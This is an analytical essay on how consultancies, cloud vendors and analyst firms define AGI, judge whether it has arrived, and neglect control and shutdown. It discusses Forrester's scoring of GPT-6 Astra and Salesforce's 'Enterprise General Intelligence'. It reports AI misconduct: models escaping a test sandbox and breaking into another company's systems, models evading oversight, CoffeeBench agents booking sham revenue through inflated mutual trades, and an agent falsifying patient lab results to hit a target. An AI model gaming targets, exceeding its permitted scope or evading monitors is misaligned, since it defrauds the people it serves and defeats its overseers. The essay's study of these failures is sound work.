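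That is a serious problem for a company thinking of deploying AGI, because it needs a means of control that may not work. Bain tells leaders to ask how AGI affects their industry, what strategies would prepare them and who they should partner with. Its answers are AI literacy, workforce development, ethical governance and "strategic consultants who understand AGI's implications". It doesn't suggest keeping AGI out of certain roles or waiting for evidence that the controls hold. A governance plan could include a way to shut the system down, but Bain doesn't mention one. The closest it comes is an earlier recommendation to enlist independent oversight so that AGI follows ethical guidelines.

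The omission is worse because the benefits Bain expects from AGI include automating executive-level strategy, managing financial portfolios, overseeing supply chains and running smart electricity grids. A company that handed these jobs to AGI would struggle to take them back quickly, and a power grid is the kind of critical infrastructure where Jonker and McGrath think a drifting AGI could be catastrophic.

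Bain gives a 50 per cent likelihood of "full AGI use" between 2040 and 2061, but says that business leaders must start planning now and offers to assess their "AGI readiness". It applies this urgency to competitive strategy, not to the control problem, which is first on its list of concerns.

### AWS, LatentView, Databricks and TechTarget

AWS's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* has no section on risk. It describes AGI as the pursuit of systems that can learn new skills, understand themselves reasonably well and exercise "autonomous self-control". That phrase also appears in the 2007 definition that Burnell and colleagues quote, and in both it means the machine's control over itself.

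AWS lists three challenges for AGI research. AI must make connections between different fields, as people do when they apply educational theory to the design of a game. It needs emotional intelligence, which AWS considers necessary for creativity. It must also perceive shapes, colours, tastes, smells and sounds as accurately as people do. All three are gaps in ability, and closing them could make control harder. For example, a system that recognises people's feelings well would be better able to persuade them not to switch it off.

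The list is also out of date. AWS says current models can't make connections between domains, although general-purpose models now do this routinely. For each of the five technologies it associates with AGI research, AWS names at least one of its own products, such as Amazon Lex for language and Amazon Rekognition for vision. It calls AGI "a distant goal" but ends with "Get started with AGI by signing up for an AWS account today".

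LatentView's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists operating on long tasks "without human oversight or task-specific configuration at each step" among the core characteristics of AGI. The phrase "at each step" may mean only that people don't check every step, rather than that nobody supervises the AI. Even on that milder reading, LatentView presents less supervision as a mark of progress. It calls agents that complete work in law, medicine and finance "without continuous human oversight" "functional AGI", and says they arrived in 2026.

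LatentView does devote a full section to safety. It warns that AGI could pursue its objectives in ways people cannot "predict, understand, or reverse", explains why a slightly wrong goal could do great harm, and asks whether governance can mature before the technology does. But its advice to companies is much like Bain's. It recommends building up data infrastructure, AI literacy and governance frameworks, and investing in "data science services", which LatentView sells.

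Databricks also covers misalignment and existential risk. It says an AGI with the wrong objectives could cause substantial harm "even if operating as designed", so testing for malfunctions wouldn't be enough. It also notes that some experts consider existential risk speculative or distant, and that there is no consensus on regulation. It then turns to its own products for companies that want to use AI now.

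TechTarget, the trade publisher that reused McKinsey's examples, offers no AI product on its page. It covers the dangers of AI mainly by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted AI beyond human "comprehension and control". The page also says that people still need to oversee AI tools, but the reason it gives is that the tools make mistakes or lack current information.

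| Page | Definition of AGI | Date | Risks | Correcting or stopping it | Advice or offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Matches or exceeds people across any task | Range of forecasts, including 50% by 2047 | "Alignment risks", once | No mention | Agent-building software; consulting |
| Bain | Can learn any intellectual task | 50% likelihood of full use between 2040 and 2061 | Existential risk, jobs, accountability, military use | People must be able to, but controls may fail | Literacy, governance, Bain's consultants |
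| AWS | Human-like intelligence that teaches itself | "Distant goal" | None | No mention | An AWS account |
| LatentView | Matches or surpasses people at virtually all intellectual tasks | 2027 to 2061 | Misalignment, misuse, concentrated power, jobs | Warns of irreversible harm; no requirement | Data, skills, governance, data science services |
| Databricks | Full range of human-level intellectual tasks | Uncertain, perhaps never | Misalignment, existential risk, jobs | Names control as a problem; no requirement | Databricks' products |
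| TechTarget | Any task a person can do | 2029, according to Kurzweil; many experts doubt it is possible | Human extinction, according to Hawking; errors | Oversight of current tools only | None |

### Commercial interest or the limits of a glossary

Commercial interest could explain why IBM and AWS don't discuss who could stop an AGI. Both pages direct readers to products for building AI, and a paragraph about machines that people can't switch off would do little to help sell them. IBM also promotes different products depending on the subject. Its AGI page ends with tools for building agents, while its alignment and superalignment pages end with governance software. The superintelligence explainer is an exception, because it also warns about control but ends with a general platform for deploying AI.

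But commercial interest can lead companies to warn about AGI as well as to stay silent. Bain, LatentView and Databricks all have something to sell, and all three raise the problem of control. A consultancy may even gain from describing a frightening problem, because worried executives ask for help. Since commercial interest could explain both the pages that warn and the pages that don't, it is a weak explanation unless it also predicts which companies will warn.

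The glossary format offers a more innocent explanation. A definition of AGI doesn't need to cover everything that might follow from it, and IBM has separate pages for alignment and superintelligence. TechTarget, which has no AI product to sell on its page, splits the subject in a similar way, and its entry on superintelligence lists "unpredictability and loss of control" first among the dangers. This is the best evidence for the innocent explanation, although a trade publisher has its own reasons to keep technology vendors happy. Lack of space is an unconvincing excuse, because LatentView fits a section on risk into a shorter page than IBM's, and Bergmann and Downie include an extract from a conversation with ELIZA.

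Editorial records would be the best evidence of whether commercial interest or the format explains the omission. A draft from which the marketing department had cut a section on risk would suggest commercial interest, while a style guide that assigned all discussion of risk to the alignment page would suggest the format. Outsiders could check whether warnings appeared when a company began to sell governance tools, by comparing archived versions of its page with product launch dates. They could also compare vendors' pages with AGI entries of similar length from universities and encyclopaedias. If those entries leave out control as often, the format is probably responsible.

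Bain's page raises the control problem but doesn't address it in its section of advice, so the format can't explain the omission. Perhaps Bain had no solution to recommend, since nobody has a proven method for controlling AGI, but it could still have advised clients to keep AGI away from power grids until somebody does. Seeing the advice Bain gives to paying clients would help explain the omission. That advice may include limits on deployment and plans for shutdown, which would mean Bain reserved them for customers. Otherwise, the warning on the website has had little effect on Bain's own work.

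## Forrester and Gartner on whether AGI has arrived

Vendors can be vague about when AGI will arrive (AWS calls it "a distant goal"), but analyst firms find that harder because clients pay them to say which technologies to invest in now and which can wait. In September 2026, Forrester told its clients that AGI had arrived. A year earlier, Gartner's annual chart of AI technologies had put AGI more than ten years away. Much of the gap arises because the firms define AGI differently and their dates refer to different milestones.

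### Forrester's definition and four stages

Forrester set out its position in August 2025 in a client report, *The Quiet Roar of Artificial General Intelligence*. The public summary, *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?*, defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many domains by acquiring skills, working with people and other machines, and making its own software tools. Forrester chose abilities that a client can observe and deliberately avoided comparisons with human intelligence, whereas OpenAI, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues all measure AGI against people. A system could therefore meet Forrester's definition and still be much worse than a person at most cognitive tasks.

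Forrester expects AGI to develop in four stages:

1. Competent AGI works within one domain under close supervision. It carries out tasks over several days and critiques its own work.
2. Independent AGI works across related domains with minimal oversight, negotiates priorities and builds systems for whole departments.
3. Strategic AGI manages long-running projects across many domains, develops new knowledge and may even found businesses.
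4. Superintelligent AGI surpasses people in most intellectual work.

In Forrester's stages, supervision decreases as ability grows, so there is no obvious place for a very capable system that a company keeps under close supervision. Morris and colleagues allow for such a system by putting autonomy on a separate scale. Forrester's stages also make less oversight look like progress, as LatentView's page does.

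Forrester says it can't predict the impact of the fourth stage and advises clients not to focus on it because it is "pure speculation". That is sensible advice for next year's budget, but the question of control comes up earlier, at the third stage, which Forrester does want clients to plan for. At that stage, software could be running a supply chain or a company of its own with little supervision.

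The risks covered in the trade press were social and political. According to FutureCIO's *Artificial General Intelligence is advancing faster than expected, Forrester finds* (2025), Forrester warned of geopolitical tension and of middle classes left behind, and urged companies to prepare through training and governance. The article also gives a 1,000 per cent fall in the cost of AI models over three years, which is impossible, and a possible cost of $128 quintillion for fully autonomous systems, about a million times the world's annual economic output. Both figures were probably misreported.

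### Huang's announcement and Marcus's objection

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data-centre campus there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

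The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly had one, though that doesn't make his claim false.

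Huang's changing standards are a better reason for doubt. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Roytburg notes that the September post didn't mention the $1 billion test.

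On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. TNW reports that Pachocki called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The essay gave anyone assessing Astra that week a reason to ask about control.

### How Forrester scored GPT-6 Astra

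Forrester agreed with Marcus that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but now cited a ten-item list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Forrester thought several items on the list described superintelligence. Forrester has a point about one item that Roytburg mentions, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. But most people could manage another item, laughing at the right moments in a film.

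Forrester then applied its own criteria. Its main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play them and recorded how many actions they needed.

Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, for about $26,000, with the foundation's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9 per cent, for about $19,000, with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In another run with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

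OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is therefore with 62.7 per cent. Many reports, including TNW's own, had used 99.9 per cent instead.

Forrester scored Astra as follows:

| Criterion | What stage one requires | Forrester's evidence | Forrester's verdict |
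|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-building | Combining existing tools into more complex ones | Astra wrote its own Python libraries during the games | Met; Astra "skipped ahead" |
| Self-learning | Spotting gaps in its knowledge; refining its actions through memory and self-critique | Astra did this during the games, but the learning ended with each run and needed a special harness | Just barely met |
| Collaboration | Clarifying goals through back-and-forth with people | Current models already do this, "if unreliably" | The "thin leg" |

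Forrester concluded that Astra was a competent AGI but not an independent one, and that AGI was here but "barely competent".

Forrester published its criteria 13 months before applying them, which strengthens its verdict because it could not have fitted them to Astra. Huang had no such criteria. But Forrester says stage one arrived "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own forecast for that stage was 2026 to 2030.

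Forrester mentions Astra's 62.7 per cent score and its Python libraries in the same sentence, but they come from different tests. Astra wrote the libraries in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) for running code. In a maze game with guards, for example, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no code interpreter. Astra can evidently build tools, but these runs don't show that it used any to score 62.7 per cent.

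Forrester also exaggerates how suddenly the scores rose when it says that frontier models scored only 1 per cent before Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent in July, and TNW reports that the same model cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. If results achieved with a harness count towards AGI, Forrester might have had to call this older model AGI.

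Forrester did not score Astra on every part of stage one. A competent AGI should carry out related tasks over several days, but Forrester offers no evidence that Astra can, and it cites no test of collaboration. Stage one also requires a system to work in only one domain, while Forrester's general definition of AGI requires it to pursue goals "across domains", so a system can be a competent AGI without meeting that definition.

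The word "competent" may also mislead. Forrester's competent AGI is a closely supervised specialist. The "Competent" level defined by Morris and colleagues is much more demanding because it covers most cognitive tasks. ARC Prize, whose test supplied the evidence, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

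Scores have risen further since then. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05. The same table lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95, so these figures are evidently comparable with Astra's higher result and not with the 62.7. By Forrester's reasoning, at least three companies now have a model that could pass for competent AGI if it also collaborates well enough.

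### What a control criterion would have added

Stage one assumes close supervision, but none of the three criteria tests whether people can supervise the system closely. When Astra came out, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

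Other evidence favoured Astra. In July it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then developed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

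A fourth criterion could have covered whether the system stays within its permitted scope, whether a supervisor can see what it is doing, and whether it stops when told to. Astra would have passed the first part on OpenAI's test and raised concern on the second. Neither result shows whether it would stop when told to. A client deciding how much access to give Astra would have learned more from this mixed result than from the phrase "barely competent".

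The criterion would not necessarily have changed the verdict. It would have mattered more for the question Forrester wants clients to discuss, about what they would do differently if independent AGI arrived next year. Independent AGI works with minimal oversight, so clients need to know what evidence would justify removing the supervisor. Forrester's post offers a guidance session but does not specify a test for making that decision.

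### Gartner's five perspectives

Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as the "currently hypothetical" capability of a machine to match or surpass people across all cognitive tasks. The machine would also learn and adapt by itself, in physical and virtual environments, in pursuit of "predetermined or novel goals". Gartner doesn't say who would choose the novel goals or whether anybody could veto them.

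Rather than forecast a date, Gartner describes five perspectives that a leader might take:

- AGI is coming. Companies should look out for progress that exceeds expectations.
- AGI is impossible, because real intelligence needs a living body. People who hold this view should watch for AI advances to slow, and reassess their beliefs now and then.
- AGI is unpredictable. It may take a form nobody expects and could already be here, which makes it hard to plan for.
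- AGI is irrelevant, because systems that solve hard problems in one field matter more.
- AGI is a vision. It may never exist, but pursuing it could still produce useful inventions.

Gartner's format helps an executive question a confident colleague, because each perspective comes with a benefit or with signs that would support it. As a forecast, it can hardly be wrong, because it covers both "imminent" and "impossible". It also omits the well-known position that AGI is possible and people may be unable to control it. Gartner comes closest to this position under "irrelevant", where it says that more general systems might cause new problems "beyond hallucinations and bias".

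Gartner's answer on when AGI will arrive is now dated. The company reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI in 2025 and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2029, while others thought it unlikely before 2050 or even 2100.

### AGI on the Hype Cycle

Gartner takes a firmer position in its Hype Cycle, an annual chart that plots expectations for technologies against time on a single curve. Expectations rise after an "Innovation Trigger" to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", then fall into a "Trough of Disillusionment" when early adopters report poor performance and low returns. They recover along a "Slope of Enlightenment" as people learn how to use the technology, and level off at a "Plateau of Productivity" when it becomes mainstream. Gartner says this often takes three to five years, though some technologies drop out along the way. Its analysts separately estimate each technology's benefit and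 the number of years until mainstream adoption.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed AGI before the peak, rated its benefit as "transformational" and its maturity as "embryonic", and put mainstream adoption more than ten years away. The analyst Pieter den Hamer argued that larger models were unlikely to overcome the unreliability and limited reasoning of deep learning, let alone achieve AGI. According to a summary by Spotlight AR (2025), the 2025 edition kept the "embryonic" rating and the estimate of more than ten years.

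These estimates don't flatly contradict Forrester's, since a technology can arrive in 2026 and still take until 2036 to become mainstream. But den Hamer also wrote that AGI itself was unlikely to emerge in the near future. The two firms' definitions matter most here, because Astra could meet Forrester's three criteria and still fall well short of doing every cognitive task a person can do.

Gartner's 2024 entry on AGI lists job losses and an AI-triggered arms race under "Obstacles", because they might provoke a backlash and a ban. Gartner thus treats the dangers of AGI as something that could slow its adoption. It advises keeping stakeholders' expectations realistic, following scientific breakthroughs and governing the risks of current AI, such as bias. It considers people who worry about AI replacing humanity "overly concerned".

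Like IBM and McKinsey, Gartner discusses control more under another term than under AGI. The same 2024 report has an entry on "autonomic systems", which learn from experience and change their own behaviour. Gartner says these systems will need guardrails to keep them from learning dangerous or illegal behaviour "when no human is validating the system". But it also says they are valuable where "real-time monitoring and control aren't practical".

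### Criticism of the Hype Cycle

In *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, the software firm Pragmatic Coders calls the Hype Cycle "a flawed model, but a useful one". Gartner's own reports show some of the flaws. The curve implies that technologies move forward through the phases, but in 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services backwards. It also rated the benefit of nearly every technology on that year's chart as high or transformational, and none as moderate, which gives buyers little help in choosing between them.

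The chart may also influence the expectations it measures. Spotlight AR says that vendors can use it to align their products and messages with the market, while buyers use it to decide when to invest. Vendors also have an incentive to distribute editions that make their products look timely. Broadcom's VMware business distributed the 2024 report with its own advertising, and the software company Hyland gives away *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* (2026).

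AGI fits Gartner's hype cycle particularly badly, because disillusionment sets in when customers are disappointed, and a hypothetical technology has no customers. Gartner nonetheless filled in its template for AGI in 2024, listing a market penetration of "less than 1%" and five "sample vendors", including IBM and OpenAI.

Gartner's public article on the 2026 Hype Cycle for AI doesn't mention AGI, so it doesn't show whether Astra changed Gartner's estimate. Readers have to fill in a contact form to see the full chart. Eight days after Huang's announcement, ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026) reported that Gartner analysts Daryl Plummer and Kristin Moyer considered AI and its main developers not yet mature enough for corporate use.

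### "Control ahead of capability"

In the title of its public article of 1 October, Gartner (2026) says that the latest Hype Cycle "Puts Control Ahead of Capability". Gartner argues that the main question for companies is now whether they can account for what AI does and costs, rather than whether they can build with it.

According to Gartner, only 17 per cent of organisations have deployed AI agents, and more than 60 per cent expect to do so within two years. Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The October article describes the 17 per cent figure as true "today", but it comes from a survey that Gartner had reported by April in *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026), so the true figure may have been higher by October.

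"Control" here has three parts:

- Governance means enforcing company policy on AI systems and managing the identities under which agents act.
- Visibility means monitoring that catches silent failures and answers that are plausible but wrong. Gartner warns that the tools are immature and that many cover only one layer of a company's AI.
- Cost control means sending work to a suitably priced model, limiting the budget of each session, and using "circuit breakers" that cut off spending.

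Companies need this kind of operational control. About 11 per cent of organisations don't know what their own department spent on AI in 2025, according to another Gartner survey. In the warehouse example, monitoring might reveal the forty pallets of printer paper before the lorry arrived, and a policy tool could block any order above €5,000.

A circuit breaker could even stop the runaway agent if the agent still ran on computing power that the distributor paid for, but not if it had opened an account elsewhere. The breaker responds only to spending, so an agent that misbehaved without spending much would not trip it. Gartner's article puts control first, but it doesn't discuss agents that resist or evade their owners, so it takes no position on loss of control.

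Gartner's work on business risk has a similar emphasis. In November 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that miscalculating AI strategy and losing out to competitors that use AI had both entered its top five emerging risks for companies.

### HFS Research and the cost of oversight

HFS Research, a smaller analyst firm, shared Forrester's urgency well before Astra existed. Its *Read the AGI tea leaves, and build for it now* (2026) describes AGI as AI that can think, reason and learn about any subject as a person can, and calls it "nigh". The evidence was mostly indirect: new agent products, investment in AI that learns from small amounts of data, and an alliance between OpenAI and consultancies including McKinsey and BCG. HFS interprets the alliance as preparation for imminent AGI, although McKinsey still says in its own explainer that AGI is decades away.

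| Question | Forrester | Gartner | HFS Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools | Matches or surpasses people across all cognitive tasks | Thinks, reasons and learns like a person in any domain |
| Date | First stage reached in September 2026 | More than ten years to mainstream adoption (2025) | "Nigh" (early 2026) |
| Risks | Geopolitical tension; middle classes left behind | Job losses, arms race, public backlash | Falling behind rivals |
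| Correcting or stopping it | No requirement; supervision shrinks by stage | No requirement for AGI; policy, monitoring and budget limits for current AI | No requirement for AGI; escalation to people for agents |
| Advice | Readiness training; a session with Forrester | Realistic expectations; governance of current AI | Rebuild one business unit around agents |

HFS lists "lower oversight cost" among the signs that AGI is getting closer, meaning that people should spend less time on review. Review time is a risky measure to use alone because it falls both when an agent makes fewer mistakes and when reviewers get bored and approve everything. A company would need to check a sample of the agent's work independently to tell the two apart. HFS pairs the measure with "safer autonomy", meaning that the system "does less dumb stuff while acting", but doesn't say how to measure that.

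HFS is more careful in its practical advice, which tells companies to choose one business unit, divide its work into clearly constrained steps, and make sure they can detect an agent operating outside known boundaries. People become "governors" who set rules and handle the cases that agents escalate to them. This is more specific about control than Forrester's public advice. But HFS expects that AGI systems "won't need endless guardrails and scripting", so it seems to regard many of these constraints as temporary.

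HFS has also brought its forecast forward twice. It first expected software to run whole business units, with one person in charge, by 2030. It then said 2028, and in early 2026 it said the end of that year was "looking realistic". In Gartner's survey, more than four in five organisations had not yet deployed an agent.

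## Salesforce's "Enterprise General Intelligence"

While Forrester and Gartner disagree about whether AGI has arrived, Salesforce has told its customers to aim for Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) instead. The company sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a firm's sales and support. In an interview for Goldman (2025), in *Wanted*, its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, called AGI "a moving target" because people keep adding new tasks. He thinks companies need a reliable AI agent more than a genius, and he calls this goal EGI.

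In Salesforce's *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*, Savarese defines EGI as AI for business that "excels in both capability and consistency". Capability includes reasoning through business rules, working with several software systems and delivering "value aligned with business goals". Consistency means predictable results, smooth integration with existing systems and "rigorous adherence to governance frameworks".

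Savarese plots the two qualities on a grid and compares each corner to a type of athlete. A "Prodigy" is brilliant but erratic, a "Workhorse" does simple things dependably, and a "Generalist" is weak on both qualities. EGI is the "Champion", which is strong on both. He writes that Champions are "already beginning to emerge".

Savarese treats obedience to company rules as part of consistency, although an agent can consistently break a rule. In a follow-up post, Salesforce says EGI carries out workflows "to deliver outcomes without human intervention", and lists missed revenue, broken processes and damaged customer relationships as the risks of getting it wrong.

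### Jagged intelligence and the benchmark of easy questions

EGI is meant to solve the problem of "jagged intelligence", former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for AI that does well on hard tasks but fails at simple ones. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* introduced SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions, to measure this problem.

One question adapted the riddle about a man who must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, but gave him a boat that could hold all three. He needed only one trip, yet models answered with the usual series of crossings. Another question was "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?", to which the answer is "on the calendar". OpenAI's o3-mini got this wrong after 34 seconds of reasoning, but a version set to a higher reasoning effort got it right after 49. Salesforce found that reasoning models, which work through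 a problem before answering, improved the best score by roughly 30 per cent.

The questions in Salesforce's *SIMPLE* dataset are "easy" only loosely. On the dataset's page, Salesforce says at least 10 per cent of high-school students should be able to solve each one with a pen, unlimited paper and an hour. Salesforce says most are easier than that.

SIMPLE also doesn't measure consistency in the ordinary sense, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to the river riddle every time is consistent. Salesforce concedes in a footnote that jaggedness measures capability, "or, more precisely, lack thereof", so the problem behind the consistency axis is partly a lack of capability.

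### CRMArena-Pro

Salesforce's more realistic tests have agents do simulated office work. In the first, CRMArena, agents succeeded less than 65 per cent of the time even with guided prompting. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) extended CRMArena from customer service to sales and price quotes in *CRMArena-Pro*. They set up two imaginary companies in Salesforce's software, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled them with about 84,000 synthetic records. The 19 kinds of task included sending a complaint to the right team and finding an invalid combination of products in a quote.

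In the single-turn version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a second AI model played a customer who revealed the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for what it needed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the nine models, but its success rate fell from 58.3 to 30.0 per cent at the consumer company and from 54.1 to 35.1 per cent at the business one. In nine of the 20 failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the agent hadn't gathered all the information it needed. Gemini did much better at following set workflows, succeeding in at least 83 per cent of single-turn tasks.

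They also tested whether agents would keep secrets. Simulated users asked for other customers' phone numbers, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing strategies, and the agents were supposed to refuse. The results below are percentages for the company that sells to businesses, and the refusal rates come from single-turn requests.

| Model | Tasks completed, single-turn | Tasks completed, multi-turn | Refusals, standard prompt | Refusals, told to protect secrets |
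|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 0.4 | 24.2 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 0.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 62.9 |

The standard prompt didn't tell the agents to decline such requests, so the near-zero rates are less worrying than the low rates after they had been told to. GPT-4o mini completed the fewest tasks of these five models but refused most often, so ability didn't predict discretion. Huang and colleagues report a trade-off between discretion and usefulness. Gemini's success rate on two ordinary customer-service tasks fell from 38.8 to 33.1 per cent with the extra instruction. But GPT-4o mini's didn't change, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. A company can also avoid the problem through operational control, by giving the agent no access to other customers' phone numbers.

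These scores are out of date, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier. *EGI-BENCH*, a suite presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines eight tests of business agents, including CRMArena, into a single "EGI Score". Its scores for fourteen models range from 39.4 for GPT-4o mini to 66.6 for GPT-5.5. They aren't comparable with the percentages above, and GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 led on completing tasks and planning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on "safety and abstention".

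### From research goal to product range

On 26 March 2026, Salesforce announced AI Foundry on its own website, as a programme to turn research into products with the help of customers and universities. It has three areas of work:

- Simulation environments, where agents practise on difficult cases before they meet real customers. Salesforce had already used one, called eVerse, to test its voice agents and to pilot billing agents for the hospital group UCSF Health.
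- "Ambient intelligence", which means AI that follows what people are doing and offers help before they ask.
- Agents that deal with other companies' agents, with shared guardrails, a log of decisions and a way to escalate problems.

The announcement covers capability and consistency but does not use the term EGI. Savarese used it when he presented the programme to journalists. Semjonova's *EGI Is Our True North Star* quotes him as calling EGI "our true north star for 2026-2027".

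Salesforce has also moved its products towards governance. In April 2026, some months before Gartner put control ahead of capability, it added governance controls and "guided determinism" to Agent Fabric, its product for managing AI from several vendors. (Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input.) In August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic in which Anthropic's Claude does the reasoning and Salesforce supplies the data, workflows and "governed action". In September it launched Koa, a specialist model that draws on the company's knowledge of business processes (Goldstuck, 2026, *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM know-how into Koa*). Other firms use the EGI label to sell Salesforce's range. Kasadara's vendor page, *Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI)*, applies it to a bundle that includes Salesforce's agents, data platform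 and security software.

Claudeforce weakens the contrast between EGI and AGI. Salesforce presents EGI as an alternative to the frontier labs' goal, but Claudeforce relies on a frontier lab for its general ability. If Claude became harder to oversee, Salesforce's customers would have that problem too.

Other companies have also replaced the language of general intelligence with business terms. IBM used the older phrase "augmented intelligence" for AI with a person in charge, whereas Salesforce's follow-up post describes EGI as working without a person in charge. EGI shares a weakness with the money-making test that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposed for "artificial capable intelligence", because an agent can meet a numerical target in ways its owner wouldn't want.

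### A reliable agent with a bad target

Suppose the distributor with the warehouse agent also has a sales agent and tells it to bring in €1 million of signed orders each quarter. The agent finds that small shops will order far more stock than they need if they can return all of it within 120 days. It includes this return option in every contract, and 1,000 shops sign orders worth €1,000 each. In the next quarter, 400 of them return everything. The distributor has to refund €400,000 and pay another €60,000 for transport and handling, at €150 a return.

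The agent met its target, behaved the same way with every customer and broke no written rule, so it looks like a Champion on Savarese's grid. Its consistency also made the damage worse. If it had used the clause in only one contract in ten, there would have been about 40 returns, and handling them would have cost €6,000.

Savarese's definition of capability requires "value aligned with business goals", so he could answer that this agent isn't really capable. But somebody still has to measure that value, and the distributor measured it by signed orders. A benchmark that scores agents on completed tasks has the same flaw when the task is badly specified.

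Researchers at Sakana AI and the auditor KPMG AZSA produced a more extreme case in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents run competing coffee businesses. They told the agents running two roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or lose the role. Profit didn't count, and the agents could choose their method. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. This let both book $30,000 in revenue, although neither had gained anything. Trades of this kind took place in all three runs, so the misconduct was consistent. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster under the same target, it refused such trades every time.

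The prompt invited abuse, and three runs is a small sample. No agent cheated in the main experiment, where the goal was to maximise profit. But similar failures occur under milder pressure. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 people in the database and called the changes corrections. Across all tasks, the rate of serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. A buyer can therefore test for this behaviour and choose between models, but a consistency score wouldn't reveal it.

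*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent can be consistent without producing good results. The researchers ran each task five times and scored the agent's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, which is sensible for a measure of repeatability.

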